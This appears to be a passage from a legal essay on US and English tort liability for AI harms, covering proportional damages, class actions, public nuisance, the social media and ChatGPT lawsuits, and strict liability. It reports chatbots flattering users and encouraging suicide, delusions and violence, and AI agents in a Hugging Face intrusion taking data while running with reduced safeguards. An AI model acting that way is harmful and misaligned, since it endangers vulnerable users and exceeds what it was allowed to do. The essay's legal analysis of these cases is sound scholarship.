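Sometimes the victim was already in danger, and carelessness made a good outcome less likely. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor told a patient that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the delay in treatment reduced his chance of surviving for ten years from 42 to 25 per cent. Because his chance was already below half, he could not show that prompt treatment would probably have saved him, so he asked instead for compensation for the lost 17 percentage points. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, and later explained in *Barker* that accepting his argument would have changed the whole of medical negligence law.

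Many American states do allow such claims against doctors, and courts usually award a share of the full damages equal to the chance lost. If the full loss were $1 million, a patient like Gregg would receive $170,000. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that wrongly tells a user not to worry about a lump. However, American judges have mostly confined the doctrine to medical care, partly because a doctor undertakes to give the patient the best available chance. A developer that sells its assistant as a health adviser has arguably done the same, but a developer whose general-purpose chatbot answers a medical question has a better defence.

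### Payment in proportion to probability

In 1984 David Rosenberg, a Harvard law professor, proposed that when many people are exposed to a dangerous product, each injured person should receive full damages multiplied by the probability that the product caused the injury. With a relative risk of 1.1, that probability is 1 in 11, so each of the 22,000 injured users would get about $91,000. The developer would pay $2 billion in total, the amount of harm it had caused.

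| Rule | Developer pays if *RR* is 1.1 (real harm $2 billion) | Developer pays if *RR* is 2.5 (real harm $30 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nothing | $50 billion |
| Full damages for any material increase in risk | $22 billion | $50 billion |
| Proportional payment | $2 billion | $30 billion |

Only proportional payment makes the developer pay the right amount in both cases. It also removes the jump in liability at a relative risk of 2, so every injury the developer prevents saves it $1 million.

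However, most of the money goes to people the update did not hurt. They receive $1.8 billion, while the 2,000 users it did hurt share $182 million, and each recovers only an eleventh of their loss. Someone who thinks tort law exists to make a wrongdoer repair the damage to its victim will find this hard to accept. But as long as nobody can identify the 2,000, the ordinary rule gives them nothing, so they are still better off with proportional payment.

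A practical objection is that skipping the $500 million fix would still save the developer money unless at least a quarter of the victims claimed. If only 5 per cent did, it would pay $100 million. Expert evidence on causation is expensive, so few people would sue alone for $91,000, and the number of claims would depend largely on whether a court let victims proceed together as a class.

The figures must also be reliable. Green and colleagues cite several epidemiologists who distrust small relative risks because an unnoticed difference between the groups can easily produce them. If a study wrongly found a relative risk of 1.1 for a harmless update, the developer would owe about $1.8 billion for the 20,000 ordinary injuries, none of which it had caused. The risk of such an error is a good reason to require strong proof of general causation, preferably from a randomised release, before awarding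 proportional damages.

Courts have been reluctant to try the idea. Judge Richard Posner of the federal appeals court in Chicago advocated it, but Green and colleagues reported in 2011 that no court had yet adopted it for toxic substances.

### Paying for check-ups

Some claimants ask for medical monitoring, a remedy that provides tests before people fall ill. Sindell wanted the drug companies to warn doctors and open free clinics in California to test women whose mothers had taken DES. Medical monitoring avoids the problem of specific causation because everyone exposed to the product needs the test, including those who turn out to be healthy.

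American courts disagree on whether people without a present injury can claim the cost of medical monitoring. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), New Jersey's highest court let residents recover the cost of regular check-ups after a landfill contaminated their water. Ten years later, in *Metro-North v. Buckley*, the US Supreme Court refused a lump sum for check-ups to a healthy railway worker who had breathed in asbestos, partly because it feared that very many claims would follow.

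Monitoring makes sense when an injury develops slowly and early treatment works. That rules out many AI harms, such as a fatal overdose taken on a chatbot's advice. Monitoring is more plausible for psychological dependence on a chatbot, or for a leak of personal data, where the equivalent is paying for fraud monitoring. But screening all 200 million users at $50 each would cost $10 billion, five times the expected harm. Screening only the 4 million people with very long conversations would cost $200 million, and would be worthwhile if it prevented more than 200 of the 2,000 injuries.

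### Chat logs and missing evidence

AI companies can often show exactly what their product delivered to a particular person, which DES makers could not do. Pharmacists filled DES prescriptions with whatever brand was on the shelf, and nobody kept the records for 30 years. A chatbot's log may contain every word of a conversation, with the date and the version of the model. When the developer runs the model on its own computers, the log can usually show which system was involved, so there is no need to divide liability by market share.

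This evidence disappears when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Ramakrishnan points out that the victims of a cyberattack would then struggle to prove which model the attacker had used. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. He argues that negligence, unlike strict liability, partly offsets this incentive because a jury may find the release itself careless.

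Courts could also shift the burden of proof when the defendant's own carelessness has destroyed the evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required. Nobody saw what happened. California's highest court required the motel to prove that its breach had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would have been a witness. The same argument would work well against a developer that deleted its logs to avoid lawsuits. It is less persuasive against one that deleted them to protect users' privacy, or that published its weights so that scientists could study them. (The EU's new product liability rules let judges presume causation in some cases that are too complex to prove.)

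### Persuasion, free choice and illness

A log records what a chatbot told someone, but not what the person would have done without it. If a user asks for a safe dose, receives a fatal one and takes it, the causal link is clear. It is much less clear when a chatbot spends months encouraging a lonely man's belief that his neighbours are plotting against him, and he then attacks one of them. He may already have held the belief, and he chose to act on it. Experts can estimate how often a drug causes a tumour, but they have no comparable way to measure how much a conversation contributed to a person's decision.

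Pre-existing illness makes causation harder to prove. In its answer to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI alleged that the teenager already suffered from mental illness. A prior illness does not defeat the claim, because an injury can have more than one cause. The American Law Institute gives the example of an asbestos worker who smokes. Asbestos alone multiplies his risk of lung cancer by 5 and smoking alone by 12, but together they multiply it by 60, so a jury may find that both caused his cancer.

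Mental illness and a faulty chatbot might combine in the same way. Suppose severe depression makes suicide 10 times as likely, and the chatbot triples the risk for depressed users. Of every 30 suicides among depressed users of the chatbot, 20 would not have happened without it, so the probability of causation is 67 per cent. The illness made the user vulnerable, but it does not excuse the developer. If the chatbot only hastened a breakdown that would have happened anyway, the claimant may still recover damages, though usually less.

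### Proving that the carelessness mattered

A claimant in negligence must also prove that the injury resulted from what made the developer's conduct careless. Suppose a developer skipped a month of safety tests and its model then gave someone dangerous advice. The claimant has to show that the tests would have revealed the fault and that the developer would have fixed it or held back the model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that the opacity of AI models may make this difficult to prove.

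Ramakrishnan replies that courts have long relaxed the rules when this kind of proof is unreasonably difficult. In cases about missing warnings, for example, many judges presume that the victim would have read and obeyed a proper warning. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard. The crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after anyone had last seen him, and the captain chose not to search for him. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the shipowner had to pay full damages.

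Ramakrishnan also relies on *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman developed a rare and fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan expects judges to be similarly lenient towards a family whose child died after using a chatbot, or the victims of a cyberattack in which a model may have been essential, if these plaintiffs have strong evidence of carelessness.

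This leniency suits cases with logged evidence of flagrant behaviour shortly before the injury, but it is much harder to defend for the hypothetical update. The update was careless because it made a certain injury more likely, and 22,000 people then suffered that injury, so under Calabresi's reasoning all of them could ask a jury for full damages. Yet the update hurt only one in eleven. Coincidence was an unlikely explanation in *Zuchowicz* because the disease was so rare, but here it is the most likely explanation for every claimant. For a small, well-measured rise in a common injury, proportional payment is the better rule, even though American courts have shown little interest in it.

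## Mass torts: bringing many scattered claims together

Under proportional payment, each of the 22,000 injured users in the invented example could claim about $91,000. If the expert evidence cost $2 million, nobody would sue alone, but all 22,000 could split the cost for $91 each. American lawyers call a large body of claims over the same product or conduct a mass tort, and much of the law on mass torts concerns which claimants may sue together.

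### Losses too small to sue over

A user whose AI agent wrongly spends $5 of her money may have a good claim, but she has no reason to bring it. A lawyer working for a third of the winnings would earn $1.67. As Judge Posner wrote in *Carnegie v. Household International* (2004), "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". If the agent did this to 10 million people and 1,000 of them sued and won, the developer would pay $5,000 for $50 million of harm. Better rules on fault or causation would not change that, because each claim is too small to be worth bringing even if it would win.

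### Class actions

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which most states have copied in some form, lets one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge must first certify the class by finding that it has too many members to join the suit individually, that they share a legal or factual question, and that their representatives have typical claims and no conflict of interest with the rest. If the class wants damages, the judge must also find that the common questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives. Members normally receive a notice and can opt out. The result binds everyone who stays in, whether the class wins or loses.

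The $5 losses suit this procedure well if a single software fault caused them all. One trial could settle whether the developer was liable, and a fee of a quarter of the $50 million would attract good lawyers. Getting the money to the victims is harder. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission studied consumer settlements that required people to submit a claim, and found that in the median case only 9 per cent did. An AI company could often avoid the need for claims by crediting its users' accounts. Deterrence depends on the company paying the full $50 million and not getting the unclaimed part back.

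Serious injuries are much harder to fit into a class. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), 20 asbestos companies tried to settle with people across the country who had been exposed to their products at work and had not yet sued, along with their families, a class of hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions. The US Supreme Court rejected the class because its members had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time, and different state laws governed their claims. Those who were already sick or dying wanted generous payments at once, whereas the healthy needed a fund that would still have money in 30 years, so the same representatives could not bargain for both. A settlement with all users of a faulty AI assistant would face the same conflict between users the assistant had already hurt and those it might hurt later.

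*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) created a different obstacle. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his TransUnion credit report flagged him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. A jury found for a class of 8,185 people with the same false alert, but the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to another business could recover damages for it in federal court. The majority compared the other 6,332 alerts to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a drawer.

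Suppose an AI tool wrongly labels 100,000 bank customers as likely fraudsters, and the bank acts on only 20,000 of those labels. Under *TransUnion*, the other 80,000 customers would probably get nothing in federal court, even if a statute entitled each of them to a fixed sum. The ruling concerns a limit on federal courts, so some state courts may still hear such claims.

### Separate claims before one judge

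When a class is impossible, multidistrict litigation can still spare courts and parties from repeating the same work. A panel of seven federal judges can send lawsuits with common facts from across the country to one judge, who supervises the gathering of evidence and rules on the legal arguments they share. Each claimant keeps a separate lawsuit, so the differences that defeated the class in *Amchem* matter much less. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the cases return to their original courts for trial, but most settle first. California's state courts have a similar procedure, called coordination.

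The judge usually picks a few cases for test trials, which lawyers call bellwethers. A verdict in one does not bind the other claimants, but it shows both sides how a jury reacts to the evidence and helps them estimate what the remaining claims are worth. A very large company can easily pay one award of $6 million, but 3,000 similar awards would cost it $18 billion. A defendant can make the results misleading by settling the cases it expects to lose and letting juries hear only the others.

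### Global settlements and compensation funds

Mass torts usually end in a settlement that covers nearly all of the claims. In 2007 the drug company Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to people who had suffered heart attacks or strokes after taking its painkiller Vioxx, though it had won most of the trials. Claimants had to show that they had received at least 30 pills and had probably taken some within two weeks of the injury. Administrators then awarded more points for severe injuries or long use, and fewer to claimants who smoked or had another risk factor. This system comes fairly close to proportional payment, which companies can agree to even where judges would not order it.

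Settlements of this size also put pressure on claimants to join. Merck could withdraw unless 85 per cent of the eligible claimants joined, and the participating lawyers had to recommend the deal to all their clients. A claimant who thought her case was unusually strong might struggle to find a lawyer to take it to trial.

A legislature can set up a compensation fund instead. Since 1988 a federal programme has paid Americans injured by common vaccines, using a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. The programme presumes that the vaccine caused an injury if an official table lists the injury and it appeared soon enough after the vaccination. A similar fund could help people with AI injuries that are common and hard to trace. But careful and careless manufacturers pay the same tax, so it does little to deter carelessness.

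### Arbitration clauses

Many companies' terms of use require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it had advertised as free. California's courts would have refused to enforce AT&T's ban on class claims, but the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule. Such a ban can therefore keep the user who lost $5 from joining a class action under Rule 23.

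Lawyers have partly solved this problem by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once. The company normally pays most of the fees, and in 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, at about $1,900 in fees for each. This works for claims worth hundreds of dollars, but few lawyers would sign up clients one by one for claims worth $5. Companies also sometimes fail to enforce their arbitration clauses. Microsoft could not force ChatGPT users into arbitration over claims about its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

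An arbitration clause is a contract, so it does not ordinarily bind people who never agreed to it. If someone else's agent hacks a bank account, the account's owner can go straight to court. So can a regulator, and Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, makes the same point about contracts that divide responsibility between an AI vendor and its business customers. For small losses of money, the result is rather perverse, because users with a contract claim may have no court in which to join it with others, while strangers who can go to court usually have no negligence claim to bring.

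### Public nuisance

Governments can sue over a public nuisance without identifying individual victims. The traditional examples are blocking a highway and polluting a river. A court can order the defendant to abate the nuisance, which means stopping it and either cleaning up or paying for the cleanup. The government has to prove that the defendant contributed to the overall condition, but not that the defendant injured any particular person.

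This would greatly help the victims of the invented update. No single victim can prove causation under the ordinary rule, but data from a randomised release could prove the total harm, and a judge who accepted the nuisance theory could order the developer to install the $500 million fix.

American courts disagree about whether the theory applies to products at all.

| Case | What the government argued | What happened | Main reason |
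|---|---|---|---|
| *People v. ConAgra* (California, 2017) | Three companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing that it poisoned children | The appeals court upheld an order to pay for making homes safe, but only those built before 1951 | Knowingly promoting a dangerous use helped to create the hazard |
| *Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (Oklahoma, 2021) | Misleading marketing of opioid painkillers had fuelled an addiction crisis | The state's highest court threw out an order to pay $465 million | Nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products |
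| *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (Ohio, 2024) | Pharmacy chains had dispensed opioids without proper controls | The state's highest court rejected the legal basis of an order to pay $650 million | A state statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products |

In the California case, ten cities and counties sued, and nobody could tell which company's paint was on which wall. The appeals court did not require that proof, because the wrong was promoting lead paint for houses rather than selling a particular tin. It found too little evidence that the companies had promoted the paint for interiors after 1950, so the trial court reduced the original $1.15 billion order to $409 million. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

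The Oklahoma court thought a harmful product violates the rights of the individuals it injures, not a right of the public. It also stressed that Johnson & Johnson no longer controlled its pills once it had sold them, and feared that manufacturers would remain liable forever. The company's own drugs made up only about 3 per cent of the state's opioid prescriptions. In Ohio, the legislature had already ruled out nuisance claims over products, so the court did not have to decide whether nuisance is a sensible remedy for an epidemic.

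Some of these reasons are weaker for AI. A developer that runs a model on its own computers keeps control of it and can change it overnight, which Johnson & Johnson could not do with pills it had already sold. A developer that has published a model's weights is in a similar position to Johnson & Johnson. Ohio's statute covers tangible products, so a developer that argued there that its chatbot was not a product might weaken its own defence against a nuisance claim. The objection about public rights is more persuasive. Twenty-two thousand private injuries do not obviously add up to a public one, and a court that thought they did could treat almost any popular but risky product as a nuisance. The California approach limits this danger by requiring the company to have promoted a use that it knew to be hazardous. A developer that advertised its assistant as a companion for lonely teenagers, despite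 test results showing that it encouraged self-harm, would come much closer to meeting that requirement than one that merely released the update.

### The social media cases

The largest current test of these methods concerns social media. Thousands of individuals and dozens of states have joined the federal multidistrict litigation against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the owners of YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). More than 1,300 school districts have filed nuisance suits, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*. The claimants argue that the companies designed their platforms to hook children and damaged their mental health. They blame the design rather than the posts because Section 230, a federal statute, protects online services from most liability for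 what their users publish.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who thought the verdict ended the industry's freedom to harm children. The award was $6 million, and the judge refused to overturn it (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies appealed in July. TikTok and Snap had settled just before the trial (Claims Journal, 2026). In May, Meta also settled the first school district's case before trial, after the other three companies had done so (Reuters, *Meta settles first US case over school costs*, 2026). On 30 October, Meta settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles test trial during jury selection, which left Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental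 Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

New Mexico brought its own case against Meta and won twice. In March a jury imposed a $375 million penalty for misleading consumers about the dangers to children. After a separate trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance because they had contributed to a mental health crisis among young people and made child sexual exploitation easier (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). He ordered Meta to set up a $567 million fund for five years of screening, treatment and education. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that New Mexico law generally does not allow damages for this kind of nuisance, so the judge could order Meta to pay only for repairing harm that was continuing or highly probable.

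The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*) and received about 15 per cent of that. The judge also refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms (PPC Land, 2026, *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*), but he ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta has said it will appeal (PBS, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

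The biggest sum came from a settlement with Meta. Four states went to trial against the company in the federal litigation in August, and within ten days it settled with them and most of the other states. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion. Texas reached a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but it will restrict teenagers' use at night, limit their daily time on its apps and let an independent auditor check that it complies. In *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), New Mexico's attorney general says the state stayed out because he thought the deal was weaker than what the state had already won.

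About $12 billion of the main settlement is guaranteed. Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent duties, by agreement or because a law requires it, and some of the limits on teenagers would then become stricter. This condition is a clever answer to a company's complaint that being careful puts it at a disadvantage when its rivals are not. The guaranteed money looks less impressive as a deterrent, because Meta will pay it over a decade, at about $1.2 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue. The states can spend it on things like after-school programmes and mental health services, but individuals and school districts still have to pursue their own claims.

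### How far AI cases can follow

The Social Media Victims Law Center, which brings cases against social media platforms, has already helped file the first American suit over a death that a family blamed on an AI chatbot. The argument about platform design applies easily to chatbots, which can flatter users and prompt them to keep talking, just as a platform can encourage them to keep scrolling.

AI companies may have a weaker defence under Section 230, since a chatbot writes its own answers, whereas a platform mostly displays what other people have written. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner also expects the statute to play a smaller part, in its analysis *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. The firm reports that Meta thinks the claims against it improperly avoid both Section 230 and the First Amendment, and that Meta expects to win on appeal. If Meta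 wins on the First Amendment, AI developers will benefit too.

The facts are harder to transfer. Every teenager on Instagram scrolled through much the same interface, but no two people have the same conversation with a chatbot. Even in the social media cases, each test trial involves a dispute about one person's life. Before the second round in Los Angeles, lawyers argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the claimants' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). Individual causation would take up even more of a chatbot trial.

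### Chatbot suits since *Raine*

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over his suicide at age 16. By the end of October 2026, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 suits against the company over deaths and injuries. OpenAI says that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death and that it urged him more than 100 times to seek help (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

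Many of the other cases also concern suicides or delusions, but the range of alleged harms has widened. First County Bank, acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, alleges that ChatGPT fed her son's paranoia until he killed her and then himself. In a complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), a woman claims that ChatGPT fuelled the delusions of a former boyfriend who harassed her. A Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a delay in treating a blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has replied that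 it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) approved coordinating 12 of these cases. The lawyers had first asked to coordinate eight, arguing that all eight involved the same model, GPT-4o, and harm in or after April 2025. The complaints blamed the same features, such as the model's memory of intimate details and its habit of agreeing with users. Preparing the cases would require testimony from at least 20 OpenAI employees and 15 experts, so doing it once would avoid a lot of duplicated work. The lawyers could also cite a California appeals court that had allowed 600 breast implant cases to be coordinated, even though the implants came from different makers and had failed in different ways.

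OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The order paused every case until a new judge took over, a setback for families that had sued early. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). That summary also lists Microsoft as a defendant.

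A federal ruling suggests a possible limit to coordination. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, Adams's son, is suing in federal court over his suicide, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit or wait for the state cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April. The estate's suit and the Adams suit concern the same man, chatbot and day. But a failure-to-warn claim depends on which danger OpenAI knew about, and it may have known more about the risk of suicide than about the risk of violence towards others.

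Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, instead joined Google in settling *Garcia* and four related cases in January 2026. Ramakrishnan lists the cases as coming from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. According to the National Law Review, the *Garcia* judge had let Character.AI rely on its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Because the cases settled, no appeals court ruled on that point, and the courts hearing the OpenAI cases will have to address it.

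### Attorneys general and injured users

State attorneys general have also begun to act for users. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The same month, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states, asking how it treats minors and older people, how it keeps users engaged and why its models flatter them (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

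On 14 October, eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. The main allegation is that OpenAI told parents and others that its products were safe when they were not. The examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent. (Iowa adds a claim about the testing of autonomous agents, following the intrusion into Hugging Face.)

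A state that sues over misleading safety claims usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular user's injury, and arbitration clauses don't block its suit. That makes these suits the most promising answer so far to small or untraceable harm among users. They do little for non-users, who never relied on the company's promises. They also depend on the company's public statements, so a developer could reduce its exposure by advertising more cautiously without making its model safer. Nine state courts may now reach different conclusions about the same statements.

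### Which AI harms can be joined

Class actions best suit complaints about something a company did to everyone in the same way. For example, one proposed class action against OpenAI is about collecting children's data, and another alleges that outside contractors read millions of private chats without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Plaintiffs in such cases will have to show that each class member suffered a harm that satisfies *TransUnion*, and OpenAI may try to rely on its terms of use.

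A class action over wrongful purchases by AI agents could succeed or fail depending on what caused the purchases. If a fault made an agent renew subscriptions that users had cancelled, the company's records would identify every victim and the amount each was charged. If agents overspent because they misread vague instructions, a court would have to ask what each user had authorised, and a class action would probably fail.

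Lawsuits over deaths and serious injuries after conversations with chatbots belong in coordinated proceedings, not in a class action. Grouping them by model version and type of injury seems sensible. Evidence of what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o and suicide is the same in every suicide case, but it has little relevance to a case about a schedule for reducing epilepsy medicine.

Claims from a catastrophe that starts with one event should be easier to join. If a worm escaped from a developer's laboratory and wrecked a million computers, every owner's claim would involve the same carelessness and the same cause. Only the size of each loss would differ, and the owners' difficulty would be collecting the money.

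The invented update is unusual because specific causation, normally the individual issue that breaks up a class, has the same answer for all 22,000 victims, since nobody can tell them apart. A single trial would defeat every claim under the ordinary rule. If the court used proportional payment instead, that trial could settle what fraction of her loss each victim should receive, and the court would then only have to measure the losses.

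## Strict liability for dangerous activities and for what an AI system does

Strict liability would make a developer pay for the injuries it causes even when it took reasonable care. In the invented example, a developer that installed only the $100 million filter would owe nothing in negligence to the 200 users it failed to protect, but under strict liability it would have to compensate them. American courts apply strict liability to people who blast rock with dynamite or keep tigers, and some scholars want to apply it to companies that build frontier models.

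### From a flooded mine to a two-part test

John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them. In 1860 the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords made him pay. Under the rule in that case, someone who puts his land to a "non-natural" use, by bringing onto it a thing likely to do damage if it escapes, must pay for the damage its escape causes.

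English judges have since kept the rule narrow. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), an explosion in a munitions factory injured an inspector, who lost because nothing had escaped from the premises. *Transco v Stockport* (2003) limited the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and excluded claims for personal injury. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, reports that some lawyers in its working group saw the escaping water as a useful analogy for an AI agent that behaves unexpectedly, while others were wary of calling an agent a dangerous thing.

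American courts turned the rule about land into one about "abnormally dangerous" activities. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1977, lists six factors for judges to weigh. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) reduces them to two requirements, and the claimant must meet both.

| Factor in section 520 | What section 20 does with it |
|---|---|
| A high degree of risk | Requires a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" |
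| The likelihood that any harm will be great | Treats this as part of how significant the risk is |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Requires that the significant risk remain even if everyone takes reasonable care |
| The activity is not common | Requires this |
| The activity does not suit its location | Drops it as a separate factor |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Drops it |

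An AI developer could use section 520 to argue that its models are too valuable for strict liability. That argument is irrelevant under section 20, but the developer avoids strict liability if it can show that its activity is common.

Even when an activity qualifies, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability because the danger that justifies it for blasting is flying rock and shock waves, not frightened animals. If a court called frontier models abnormally dangerous because they could help someone build a bioweapon, the family of a user who took a fatal dose on a chatbot's advice would probably still have to prove negligence or a defect.

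### A leaking tank car near Chicago

*Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows why courts rarely add activities to the list. American Cyanamid, a chemical company, had shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is flammable and toxic, by rail. The tank car began to leak in a railway yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated nearby homes, and the railway that ran the yard had to pay nearly $1 million for decontamination. The railway sued American Cyanamid, and the trial judge held the company strictly liable.

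Judge Posner, writing for the federal appeals court, reversed that ruling. Acrylonitrile does not corrode steel, so the leak must have happened because somebody had maintained or inspected the car carelessly, and negligence law can deal with carelessness. Strict liability is for accidents that care would not have prevented, where the best remedy may be to move the activity elsewhere or do less of it. Sending the chemical around Chicago was hardly practical, since railway lines meet in big cities. Posner also noted that acrylonitrile was only the 53rd most hazardous on a list of 125 chemicals that railways carried in large volumes. The claimant's lawyer conceded that the trial judge's reasoning would apply to all 52 above it.

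The decision makes it hard to argue that a model is abnormally dangerous merely because it could do terrible things. A claimant has to identify an activity, such as testing the model or publishing its weights, and show that a serious risk remains even when the developer does it carefully.

### Training, internal use and release

Training alone is the hardest of these activities to fit into section 20. A model that is still in training and has no connection to the outside world can hardly injure anyone. The risk grows if thieves can steal its weights or the developer lets it use the internet.

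Internal use is a closer match for *Rylands*, because the company keeps the model on its own computers and no customer is involved. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the Hugging Face intrusion a "perfect example" of an activity that deserves strict liability. He argues that AI models with hacking skills create a risk to other people's computers that safeguards can never fully remove. The intrusion is weaker evidence for this than he suggests, because OpenAI was running the model with reduced safeguards. We can't tell from it how much danger would have remained if OpenAI had been careful. On Posner's reasoning, that makes it a case for negligence. Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for physical harm, whereas the agents at Hugging Face took data.

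Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. A gun shop is not strictly liable for a shooting, because the danger comes from misuse of the gun and not from the sale. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in much the same position. A developer that runs the model on its own computers for customers is arguably still engaged in the dangerous activity itself, so a claimant would have a better chance against it. That would be odd, since the developer that keeps control of its model can do more to prevent harm.

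### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil has made the most sustained argument for applying strict liability for dangerous activities to frontier AI. His argument depends on three claims: that a large risk remains even when developers are careful, that building frontier models is uncommon, and that developers are best able to reduce the risk.

The claim about risk is based on the current state of the science. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a developer could follow every best practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) draws the same conclusion from developers' admissions that they do not know what their technology can do.

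Weil thinks negligence law misses this danger because courts ask narrow questions about care. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian with an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether AI companies used well-established safety methods, but not whether they should have built the model at all.

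Ramakrishnan disputes this account of negligence. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. People accept the ordinary risks of driving, but he doubts that a jury would excuse a company for releasing a model it knew it could not control. He found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

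He seems right that negligence can cover an unjustified release. But no broadening of the negligence inquiry helps people hurt by a justified one, like the 200 victims whose injuries the filter did not prevent. The disagreement is therefore over whether a developer that acted reasonably should compensate them.

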